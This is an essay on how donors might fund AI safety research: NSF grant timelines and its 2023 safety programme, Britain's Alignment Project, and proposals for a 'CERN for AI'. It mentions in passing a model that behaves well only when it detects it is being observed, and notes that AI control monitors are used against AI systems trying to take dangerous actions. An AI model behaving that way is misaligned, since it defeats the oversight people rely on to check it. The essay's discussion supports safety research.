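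Defenders of the 2022 plan accepted that the NSF would waste some money. They were reassured that a 2019 federal strategy for AI research, linked in the NSF's request, already discussed misspecified goals and value alignment. They also suggested asking the NSF to fund only concrete, empirical topics such as mechanistic interpretability. They had in mind work like the Circuits Thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering parts of an image-recognition network.

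This is a good answer to the relabelling problem. A reviewer who has never thought about the dangers of advanced AI can still judge whether an experiment has identified what a part of a network does. But a programme restricted to easily checked work might neglect some of the most serious dangers, which are hard to test for. One example is a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being observed. Interpretability is also less neglected than it was in 2022, so the same request would add less today. AI companies have their own teams, and DARPA's AI Forge covers the subject.

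The Accelerator chose other topics for 2023, though the NSF opened a separate safety programme with a private co-funder that year.

### How long researchers wait

The sceptical commenter's estimate of six months was about right. The NSF reports that decisions took an average of 5.6 months from submission in fiscal 2023 and 6.5 months in fiscal 2025, against a target of 6. Sometimes the agency stops making awards altogether. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks disruption to federal science grants, found that the NSF made no awards for 38 business days around the government shutdown in autumn 2025. In June 2026 the NSF paused awards for seven business days, with no shutdown or budget crisis to explain it.

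Researchers then wait for the award itself. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes an official at a research university where proposals under review had been waiting an average of 207 days and the wait for successful ones had reached 395 days. These figures cover only one university, but with a 395-day wait, a researcher there who applied in mid-June 2025 to study the best models of the day could have started work around the time of the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, after companies had released several newer models.

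Private funders are usually much faster, though they measure different things:

| Funder and period | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, fiscal 2025 | Average time to a decision | 6.5 months |
| NSF, one university, 2026 | Wait for successful proposals | 395 days |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Median time to a response | 29 days |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Target for a first reply | 2 weeks |

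The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to people working on AI safety and similar causes. Its figure for waiting times comes from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which also gives a mean of 54 days and reports very long waits for a small number of applicants. Open Philanthropy's two weeks covered only its reply to a 300-word summary, and successful applicants then had to write a full proposal. Other private funders can take several months over large grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also trying to give away far more money with limited staff, which could slow it down.

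Most NSF applicants wait for a decision and are then rejected. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* counts 43,532 proposals and 8,377 awards in fiscal 2025, a success rate of 19 percent. The 2026 rate is probably lower. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of a *Nature* report, put the likely total for the year at about 6,100 new grants, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. If NSF receives as many proposals as the year before, about 14 percent would succeed. NSF's computing directorate has also made fewer grants than usual, with 474 by early July, compared with an average of 838 by that point in 2021 to 2024, according to Agarwal.

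Congress had rejected the president's proposed cuts, so it did not cause this fall. Wen attributes it to two changes at the NSF. The agency moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account that its ordinary grant programmes cannot use. It also began paying for most new grants in full at the start instead of year by year, while paying off what it owed on older ones, so the same budget starts fewer projects. This second effect should fade as the NSF clears its older commitments, but it would hurt a new safety programme that began in the meantime. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 21 September, nine days before the fiscal year ended, that the agency was still more than a billion dollars behind on its grants.

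A donor can include delay in the break-even calculation. Suppose safety research loses a fifth of its value for each year it comes later, because AI is changing quickly and early results can shape what companies build. A direct grant made now keeps its full value. A public programme that starts in two years and pays $20 million a year for five years is worth about $43 million today, instead of $100 million. At a quality discount of 0.3, the break-even probability for a $2 million campaign rises from 6.7 to 15.5 percentage points. A donor who expects the important decisions about AI to come within two years should give the public programme almost no weight.

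### Unusual ideas and the power to stop

The NSF makes most of its research grants to universities and other institutions, so researchers without a post can rarely apply on their own. Private funders can pay them directly. *The grant decision boundary*, a lightly fictionalised list of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for a six-month stipend from an independent researcher studying how to detect deception in AI systems. Open Philanthropy offered funding ranging from quick payments for access to AI models to start-up money for new research organisations.

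Private funders can also back ideas that most experts dislike, because one convinced grantmaker may be enough. A review panel tends to favour proposals that none of its members strongly opposes. The NSF tries to correct for this with guidance that lets officials consider whether a risky proposal could transform its field when they put together a set of grants. But officials still depend on reviewers, who are hard to find in a small field.

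The advantage is smaller when a few donors supply most of the money. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* argued that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, has little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations, which discourages people from founding them. An idea that doesn't appeal to that foundation may have few other potential funders. Private funding can also leave research with fewer outside checks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who are reluctant to spend time writing papers because they expect human-level AI soon. Peer review has many faults, but it forces researchers to persuade someone who doesn't already agree with them.

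A donor who makes direct grants can also learn from the results. With $2 million, the donor could give four teams $250,000 each and a year later put the remaining $1 million into the one that did best. A donor who spends the $2 million on a successful campaign can't redirect the public money in this way. Continuing resolutions will keep funding a disappointing safety programme as well as a good one, and the people it funds will lobby to preserve it.

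The donor's freedom to stop funding is a risk for grantees. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving decided to close its forecasting fund while it was still reviewing applications. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools carried a notice that it would probably fund fewer projects than it had announced. The NSF's cancellations in 2025 were harsher because they affected researchers who already had grants. A government can therefore end a programme as abruptly as a donor can, but for its own reasons, and the donor who paid for the lobbying campaign will have no say.

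### Would someone else have paid?

The case for direct grants assumes that they lead to research that would not otherwise happen. One argument against this assumption gained attention after the Hugging Face incident. An AI company with commercial reasons to do safety research will spend on it until an extra dollar of safety spending brings in no more than an extra dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for research that the company would have done itself, the company can spend the money it saves on making its models more powerful.

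Governments and the public may respond in a similar way. Visible failures worry people, who then demand more safety work. As that work reduces the number of failures, people relax and the pressure drops. If so, extra safety work by a donor mostly causes others to cut back sooner. A donor who prevents small, visible failures might even delay the regulation that would have followed them.

A simple model shows how extra safety work could make catastrophe more likely. Let S be the amount of safety work, C the amount of risky capability a company chooses to build, and e^(−C/S) the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at k + C, where k is the value of life without advanced AI. It therefore chooses C to maximise (k + C) × e^(−C/S), which gives C = S − k whenever S is larger than k. If k is 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the company raises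 C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 percent. If a law holds C at 1, the same extra safety work raises the chance from 61 to 78 percent.

The model assumes that the company knows the risk and can adjust to it freely, and that each extra unit of capability is worth as much as the last. Nobody has measured how much companies cut back their own safety work when outsiders do safety research. They may instead do more, because a published method gives their teams something to build on. The argument is weakest for research that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as ambitious alignment theory or methods for verifying international treaties.

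People who accept this argument often recommend policy advocacy over safety research, but they usually mean advocacy for rules or treaties that would limit C. Their recommendation does not extend to budget advocacy, which pays for more S, just as direct grants do. If a public programme and a private grant support the same kind of interpretability research, companies can cut back equally in response to either, and q stays the same.

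Direct grants lose more to overlap between donors, because a project good enough for one donor may well be good enough for another. Suppose half of the donor's $2 million pays for work that Coefficient Giving would have funded, and staff shortages prevent Coefficient Giving from granting the money it saves to other projects. Each dollar of direct grants is then worth half as much as it seemed. That doubles q from 0.3 to 0.6 and halves the break-even probability in the five-year example, from 6.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Donors can reduce this loss by looking for projects that the large funders have missed or will not fund.

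The case for advocacy weakens further if the public programme funds work that companies want. Politicians may find it easier to support research on "reliability", which has obvious commercial uses, than research on alignment theory. If companies would have done half of the programme's useful work anyway, and the donor's own grants go to neglected topics, q falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the break-even probability doubles to 13 points.

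The thermostat also affects Δp, the chance that a campaign makes a difference. After a serious incident, Congress might fund safety research without any prompting, which would lower Δp. But a group with a draft programme ready could still influence what Congress pays for, which might be worth more than a small increase in funding.

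## The case for funding research jointly with governments

A donor can also pay part of the cost of a public research programme. If the government would not have run the programme alone, the gift brings in public money without a lobbying campaign. The donor can negotiate what the programme will fund before committing any money. However, the donor's money then has to go through the government's grant process, which causes delays.

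### The NSF's safety programme

In 2023, a year after the dispute over Murphy's plan, the NSF opened a safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The negotiations took about a year. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), came out on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, from a chatbot to a self-driving car. The NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. The smaller awards could reach $800,000 over three years and the larger ones $1.5 million over four.

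Parts of the call are close to what an alignment researcher would have written. The research was meant to prevent failures such as systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", and the call invited work on the internal logic of trained models. It also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. A project to make a medical model more accurate would therefore not qualify, even if fewer mistakes meant fewer harmed patients. But a project to make the model recognise patients unlike those in its training data, and refer them to a doctor, could qualify. The rule is sensible because safety and capabilities research overlap, and companies already have good reasons to pay for accuracy.

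A less obvious exclusion was research on securing systems against adversaries. This ruled out most work on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The donors could watch the review and see panel summaries, anonymous reviews and the researchers' progress reports, but they had no vote on applications, and the NSF made every award decision. The NSF also barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Any influence the donors had therefore came mostly from negotiating the terms.

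### What the match was worth

Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. Since Good Ventures pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, this was probably a single contribution from both partners. If so, the donors paid 25 percent of the planned $20 million and the NSF paid the other $15 million, a *match ratio* (public money per donated dollar) of three to one. Saying that $5 million turned into $20 million would count the donors' own money as a gain.

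The match ratio equals leverage only if the NSF would have spent nothing on similar work without the gift. This is doubtful because the NSF had long run a separate grant programme for cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled systems such as cars and power grids), and many of the same researchers could have applied there.

Because the NSF also spends the donor's share, the quality discount q applies to the whole programme. The value per donated dollar is therefore q × (1 + leverage), if the extra NSF money would otherwise have gone to research with no value for safety. For the $5 million gift, this gives:

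| NSF money for similar work without the gift | Leverage | Value per donated dollar if q = 0.3 | q needed to match direct grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| $5M | 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| $10M | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $15M | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

At a discount of 0.3, the gift beats direct grants only if the NSF would have spent very little on similar work.

However, the donor's influence on the terms may be worth as much as the extra money. If the NSF would have spent the full $15 million anyway, on research worth 0.1 times as much per dollar as direct grants, and the negotiated terms raised this to 0.3, the improvement would be worth $3 million in direct grants. The donor's own $5 million would add $1.5 million, so the gift would return 0.9 per dollar even though it drew no extra money from the government.

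These returns are small compared with what advocates hope for, but much more certain. A lobbying campaign will probably fail, whereas a donor negotiating a match knows the ratio before signing and can decline. The delay is a bigger problem, because the first awards came about twenty months after the talks began. If safety research loses a fifth of its value each year, that wait alone would reduce the best case in the table from 1.2 to about 0.83.

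### What the NSF paid for

The NSF announced the first awards in late 2023, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that would monitor a robot or self-driving car and intervene when needed. Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed to test driving software against rare but realistic scenarios. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied power systems, and other teams worked on robotics, autonomous systems and reinforcement learning with safety guarantees. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked on detecting data unlike a system's training data.

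Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois worked on verifying and enforcing safety constraints on what AI systems generate.

A donor worried about advanced general-purpose AI might count only those two. If they were of average size and as good as the donor's own grants, q would be 2/11, or about 0.18, which is too low to match direct grants even in the best case. That estimate is probably too low, since some of the other methods may carry over to advanced AI. Princeton's supervisor, for instance, resembles the monitoring used in AI control. Still, a q much above 0.3 is hard to justify.

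The sceptical commenter of 2022 was largely right that academics in neighbouring fields would get most of the money. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur and colleagues (2025) describe most of the programme's investigators as having roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification). But these researchers did not need to relabel their work, because the NSF had asked applicants for a precise safety property, the assumptions behind it and rigorous evidence that the system satisfied it. These are much easier to provide for a drone that must not hit the ceiling than for a chatbot. The terms kept out work that only improved performance, but they also favoured robotics, so a donor negotiating a similar programme should ask for a minimum share of the funding to go to work on general-purpose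 models.

The NSF selected more investigators in 2024, in a second round worth about $9 million if it kept to the planned total. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived, so researchers can no longer apply.

### What the researchers concluded

In February 2025 the programme's investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania with researchers in machine learning theory and language models. The organisers invited them because they thought the existing grantees covered too little of the subject. The participants agreed that safety has no single definition, because the same mistake can be trivial in one setting and catastrophic in another. They wanted developers to treat safety as a design goal from the start, alongside accuracy.

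They acknowledged the limits of their methods. Formal verification can prove that a system behaves safely even in the worst case, but it does not scale well, and strong guarantees are difficult to get for large language models. Statistical methods suit complex systems better but can miss rare failures, and they become unreliable when conditions change. Interpretability research sometimes covers only toy examples. One working group discussed jailbreaks and poisoned training data, which the 2023 call had ruled out.

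Alur and colleagues also make much the same case for government funding as outside advocates do, though academics like them would receive the money. The workshop's broader agenda would have made a better call for proposals than the one the NSF issued in 2023, but the agenda came a year after the programme's last deadline.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute runs a joint fund, the Alignment Project, that is closer to what an alignment donor would design. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Researchers could receive up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The other founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, and the British public bodies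 UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and venture funders joined. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million and named the first 60 grants, which average about £450,000. More than 800 teams from 42 countries had applied. UK AISI staff shortlisted 101 teams and helped them improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The process took less than seven months from launch.

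The grants went to a wider range of fields than the NSF's did. LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system with little capacity to act on its own, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

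Like the NSF's, these projects bring in academics from neighbouring fields, but they bear directly on general-purpose AI. One likely reason is that UK AISI had its own alignment researchers, who could write the research agenda and recognise a proposal that addressed it. The institute's *Our priority research areas* poses two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Few economists would have thought to respond to a call for end-to-end safety guarantees.

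Nobody outside the coalition can calculate a proper match ratio, because the announcement of the grants gives OpenAI's contribution (£5.6 million, about 21 percent of the total) but not the government's. The other £21.4 million is almost four times OpenAI's contribution, but it can't be counted as leverage because some of it came from other companies and donors, and the government had committed its share before OpenAI joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the gift as paying for more projects from a pool that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 grants. That may be an excellent use of the money, but it is a direct grant that uses the government's reviewers.

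The long list of public partners can be similarly misleading, because three of them belong to the British state. Money moved between British agencies does not increase public research spending unless the Treasury replaces it.

### Applying for grants to teach the funders

Some people in the field think that safety organisations should influence public funders by applying for their grants. They expect that as voters become worried, governments will start spending much more on AI safety without knowing what to fund. Well-connected nonprofits that know little about the subject would then apply first, and officials would come to see their projects as normal and serious alignment proposals as strange. In their view, safety organisations should therefore apply now, before the large programmes open, so that officials judge later proposals against good work.

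The obvious drawback is the time it takes to apply. A study of federally funded astronomers and psychologists in the United States found that an average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and a collaborator 55 hours. At the NSF's 2025 success rate of 19 percent, a team would spend about 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks, on applications for each award it won. An $800,000 grant would still bring in almost $900 per hour spent applying, so the money alone could justify the effort, at least for a team with a typical chance of success. Payment in arrears can also be a problem for small organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a separate scheme, the Challenge Fund, that normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones. A nonprofit without reserves could struggle to cover salaries while it waits.

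It is less clear whether applications teach officials anything. The first grants may not set the standard for long, since the workshop's organisers invited researchers from other fields to widen the agenda after the NSF programme's two rounds. Applying can also backfire, because an official who rejects a strange proposal on the advice of reviewers who didn't understand it will probably reject the next one too. Each NSF proposal usually goes to between three and ten outside reviewers, and applicants may suggest names. Alignment researchers could volunteer as reviewers, since the agency has trouble finding them for small fields. Reviewing ten proposals affects ten decisions and probably takes less time than writing one application. A donor could encourage both applying and reviewing by paying for grant writers and for researchers' time on panels.

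### Whether the influence lasts

The donors' influence on the NSF's programme lasted for two rounds. Some of the larger grants may run into 2028, and the researchers they support may stay in the field for much longer. But the call had a fixed end date, so it lacked the protection that continuing resolutions give to programmes already in the budget. The NSF's newer safety work, through AI Forge, is a partnership with DARPA, and it is hard to tell whether the earlier programme influenced it.

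Britain's fund has also stalled. When the UK AI Security Institute named its first grantees in February 2026, it promised to open applications for another round that summer. By August, the institute had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The people who ran the work have been leaving too. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, left in 2026 to start an alignment nonprofit, which researchers from the institute's alignment team helped found. It was first called Sequent and soon became Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for the move, plans to remain an adviser and urges others to join the institute. Irving also thinks that success inside government leads to more success, because officials give more freedom to teams that have used it well, which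 is a reason to expect some of the influence to last. But if much of UK AISI's value as a partner came from a few experts, a donor needs to consider who will be choosing the grants in three years.

The new organisation also received its direct grant quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, the full grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving did not need a government partner to fund alignment at this scale, which weakens the case for joint funding as a way to raise money. The remaining advantages of joint funding are the state's convening power and the chance to improve how public money is spent.

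### Who should be paying

Protecting the public from dangerous technology is usually the government's job, so donors who share the cost may be paying for work the state should fund itself. In March 2026 the British minister Kanishka Narayan, answering a parliamentary question about the national security risks of AI, cited the Alignment Project as part of the government's work on loss of control over advanced AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies and philanthropists had paid for some of that work. A Treasury official looking for savings could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for a larger share next time.

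There is no sign yet that the gifts have led the British government to spend less, and they are small compared with the core budget of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). That risk would grow if donors became the main source of money for alignment grants. A donor can guard against it by giving only when the government publishes its own contribution, and by making each later gift conditional on that contribution not falling. AISI already asks Challenge Fund applicants to propose research that would not happen without its money, and donors could ask AISI whether the research they support would happen without theirs.

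It matters less if AI companies take over some of the government's costs, because they create much of the risk. A tax or levy on them might also raise the money more reliably than voluntary gifts would. A company could still recover the cost by cutting its own safety research. OpenAI says it supports outside work on theory and unusual ideas because AI companies have no particular advantage there. If that is right, the fund mostly pays for research that OpenAI would not have done itself, so the company has little research of that kind to cut.

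### Company partners and the research agenda

OpenAI says its money did not influence how UK AISI chose projects. This is believable because, by the company's account, the selection was already under way when it gave the money. The sample projects also do not look like product development. For example, LawZero is trying to build an AI with as little agency as possible, which is almost the opposite of what the large companies sell.

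Anthropic and AWS, however, were partners from the start, and companies also have links to the advisory board. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that one adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board and another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute expects its advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus, which could matter more than a vote on individual grants. Most of the advisers are academics, though, and the most visible conflict of interest involves one of them, Bengio, whose organization, LawZero, received a grant. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in that decision.

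Companies could have more effect on which research a fund never considers. The project supports technical ways of making AI systems safe, which the companies need and can use. They would welcome research less if it might show that a certain kind of system cannot be made safe, or that developers should slow down. A government that relies on OpenAI for a fifth of its fund might hesitate to invite such research, and nobody would notice the omission because researchers would not have written the proposals. A donor joining the fund could ask UK AISI to publish each partner's share and to adopt the NSF's rules, which let partners watch the review but not vote, and bar their employees from taking part in proposals.

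## The case for an international laboratory, or "CERN for AI safety"

Britain's Alignment Project has foreign partners, but one British institute decides whether to hold another funding round. Some advocates want governments to make a firmer commitment by building a permanent laboratory together. They usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and some would limit it to safety research.

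### How physicists won their laboratory

CERN builds and runs machines that no European country could easily afford alone. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring that smashes particles together. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on its design and construction over a decade. Member states together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year to CERN, each paying roughly in proportion to its national income.

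Scientists asked for CERN before governments did. The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in December 1949, and six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi won the backing of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture. Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied European governments, as Elliot Jones recounts in a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London policy institute. The governments had their own reasons to agree, which the computer scientists Hoos and Irgens explain in an opinion piece for Science Business. Europe was losing its best researchers to the United States, and no single European country could rival the two superpowers in nuclear physics. Twelve countries signed a convention in 1953 that took effect in 1954.

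Under CERN's convention, each member state has one vote on the council but sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. Because a treaty obliges members to pay, CERN can plan decades ahead, while a US agency needs a new appropriation every year.

Five years from first proposal to working treaty is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with the pace of AI development. If safety research loses a fifth of its value for each year of delay, as in the earlier example, research that starts in five years is worth about a third as much as research that starts now.

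The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The idea is attractive partly because safety research is a public good among countries as well as companies. A method that makes AI safer protects people everywhere, so each government has a reason to let the others pay for it. A treaty with fixed contributions can solve this problem because each government knows the others will pay too. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier compares local, national and international bodies for research on AI risks and prefers an international one.

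The comparison with CERN is weaker on equipment. Physicists needed one enormous machine in one place, but AI researchers can use chips in many data centres. The case for a joint AI laboratory therefore has to rest mainly on work its members couldn't do separately, such as examining several companies' models under tight security.

### What people mean by the name

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. They include at least four different ideas.

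Some proposals would create a public counterweight to the AI companies. In Bologna, scientists including the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called for a public, independent European research centre, as Tremolada reports in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Such a centre would give researchers an alternative to working for a technology company, but it would study AI in general, not just safety.

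Other advocates want an international institute to test companies' models. In the Chatham House essay, Jones suggests that such a body could negotiate access to several companies' systems and compare how safe they are, which no single company can do.

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually means an industrial policy to give Europe the chips and models to compete with the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, raised the prospect of a "multi-trillion euro market share" for the EU in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*.

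The most ambitious idea is a joint project to build the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of an international equivalent of CERN for the final steps towards artificial general intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause on bigger models if every other company agreed to one, and he replied "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

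"CERN for AI" also has a fifth meaning. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence* mentions a March 2024 proposal from the European Commission's scientific advisers for a "CERN for AI in Science", which would help other sciences use AI. A minister can therefore endorse a CERN for AI without agreeing to spend anything on safety. Campaigners who want safety research have to ask for it explicitly, preferably as a fixed share of the budget.

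### Three designs

Three of the more developed proposals differ most in how much of the work would be on safety:

| | AI Safety Project (2023) | European blueprint (2025) | 5-4-5 Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Technical safety research | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and useful applications | One leading civilian project to build frontier AI |
| Budget | None given | €30–35 billion over three years | None given |
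| Control | Left open | Representatives of member governments | Left open, with wide consent for risky decisions |
| Effort for safety | All | At least 25% for "foundational" research | Security and safety first, then capabilities |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an AI Safety Project with its own computing power and engineers. The project would sign agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Its researchers would work on detecting dangerous capabilities, on training methods that make models more reliable, and on ways to release models safely. Ho and colleagues hoped that the project's prestige and equipment would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety.

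Because countries disagree about how dangerous AI is, Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would widen later so that other countries would trust the findings. The project would publish its safety results, but it could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members to give governments a reason to join. Someone would have to decide which results count as safety results.

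This design is the closest of the three to what a safety donor wants, but it is also the least ready for a government to fund, because it has no cost estimate or voting rules. Ho and colleagues themselves were unsure that it would be the best way to make AI safer.

*Building CERN for AI*, the European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, is far more detailed. Its founding members would be the EU and its close neighbours, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The members' political representatives would sit on the board and set strategy, advised by two independent expert boards, and staff would run the laboratory day to day. Programme directors would have three months to develop and defend a plan, then five to seven years to carry it out. Some would coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe, while others would lead in-house teams on sensitive work, such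 as AI for cybersecurity, that could also help attackers.

The think tank rejected a CERN-style treaty as too slow. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, uses this form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking would lack a treaty's stability. The think tank still wants long-term funding, and cites CERN's members, who commit to pay for at least seven years.

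About €25 billion of the money would go to data centres. The Parliament Magazine's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares the whole budget to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. The laboratory's annual budget would be roughly eight times CERN's, but that is no longer large by the standards of AI companies. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, it would use up the laboratory's three-year budget in about a year.

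The blueprint reserves at least a quarter of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for foundational research. If the same share applied to the whole budget, it would provide at least €2.5 billion a year, more than all the donors in the field combined expect to give in 2026. But "foundational" covers interpretability and systems with mathematical guarantees as well as work to make models reason better and hallucinate less, which companies already want to do. The rest would go to large models, practical applications and hardware. If half the foundational work were as valuable for safety as the donor's own grants, and everything else were worth nothing, the quality discount would be 0.125.

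Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes his 5-4-5 Plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Under the plan, a coalition of companies and countries would eventually run the world's most advanced AI project. The numbers refer to high levels of security, safety and capability. The coalition would first reach level 5 security, so that nobody could steal its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Next it would work out how to reach level 4 safety, and only then build level 5 capabilities and distribute the benefits.

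During the safety stage, each company's experts would try to break the other companies' models. Outside scientists would get secure access for interpretability research, and the members would agree on how much risk to accept before making the models more powerful. Brundage thinks pooling would also allow the project to slow down. A company with close rivals loses ground if it stops to fix a safety problem, but a project far ahead of everyone else could stop and still be ahead.

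No company wants to hand its computing power to a joint project before its rivals do, so Brundage suggests starting small. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 percent. Companies could also sign promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. The design depends on American leadership from early on, and leaves open how to include China. Whoever controlled the project could also become extraordinarily powerful, a danger that the other two designs avoid or reduce. Brundage would spread that control by requiring wide consent for the most dangerous steps, perhaps including votes by randomly chosen members of the public.

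### What the European Commission has funded

The longest campaign for a CERN for AI began in 2017. In 2018 the researchers behind it founded CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Rüland studied their lobbying in *How to lobby for large international science projects*. They persuaded several members of the European Parliament during the debates on the EU's AI Act, wrote opinion pieces for newspapers and organised events. They argued that the laboratory would cost more than any one member state could pay, so the EU had to act. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources much as CERN does.

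The CERN name helped the campaign get attention, but it also drew opposition. ELLIS, a rival group of prominent researchers, wanted a network of institutes modelled on Europe's molecular biology laboratory, and the two groups were competing for the same limited EU funds. Critics also argued that AI does not need its computing power in one place. Rüland suggests that future campaigns propose a central hub with a network around it, which would give more countries a share of the spending.

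In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, with €20 billion of EU funding as part of a €200 billion package that includes money from industry and other sources. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) noted that there were few details. The director of Finland's national computing centre wanted the EU to get more out of its existing supercomputers first.

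Most of the money under the CERN name is for computing. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, describe two main initiatives, a set of supercomputers called AI Gigafactories and a programme called AI for Science that consists mostly of Horizon Europe grant calls. They accuse the Commission of borrowing the name while dropping what made CERN work. They attribute CERN's success to its treaty, its independence from industry and from any single government, and a council that includes both scientists and politicians. They also point to its stable funding, its single main site, and the visiting researchers who take what they learn back to their home countries.

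They have a stake in this, since CAIRNE has spent years promoting its own plan. Still, a few supercomputers and a set of grant calls are not an international laboratory. The more important problem for a safety donor is that none of the six features concerns safety. A laboratory could have a treaty, a council and decades of funding and still spend all its time helping European companies catch up.

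The Centre for Future Generations has tried to bring safety into the Commission's plans through a submission on RAISE, the EU's scheme to pool resources for AI in science. The Centre asks for a central hub and says that the AI industry invests only about 2 percent of its research budget in safety. Anthropic's figure is higher, at 6 percent, but it is a share of research compute rather than budget. Adding a safety requirement to a scheme that already has political support is probably cheaper than creating a laboratory, but it leaves the donor with less say over the rest of the scheme.

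### Access to models and researchers

A laboratory that studied only safety would not own the most capable models, so it would need companies to share theirs. Companies might refuse because visiting researchers could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues reply that different research needs different access. Outsiders can test a model for dangerous capabilities by sending it questions through an interface. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but they can often use an older model, where a leak would matter less.

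That reply covers much of the research, but not new problems that appear only in the newest models. Brundage would have researchers study those on-site or through specially designed interfaces once security is good enough. Governments could also make access compulsory. In the Chatham House essay, Jones notes that aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements, and questions how much AI companies' voluntary promises are worth without similar rules.

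Legal access would be a strong reason to prefer a public laboratory to direct grants, since donors cannot buy it. However, it depends on which governments join. The European blueprint does not include the United States as a founding member, so the laboratory could not rely on the government with the most direct authority over the leading American companies. The EU would have to use those companies' wish to sell in Europe as leverage.

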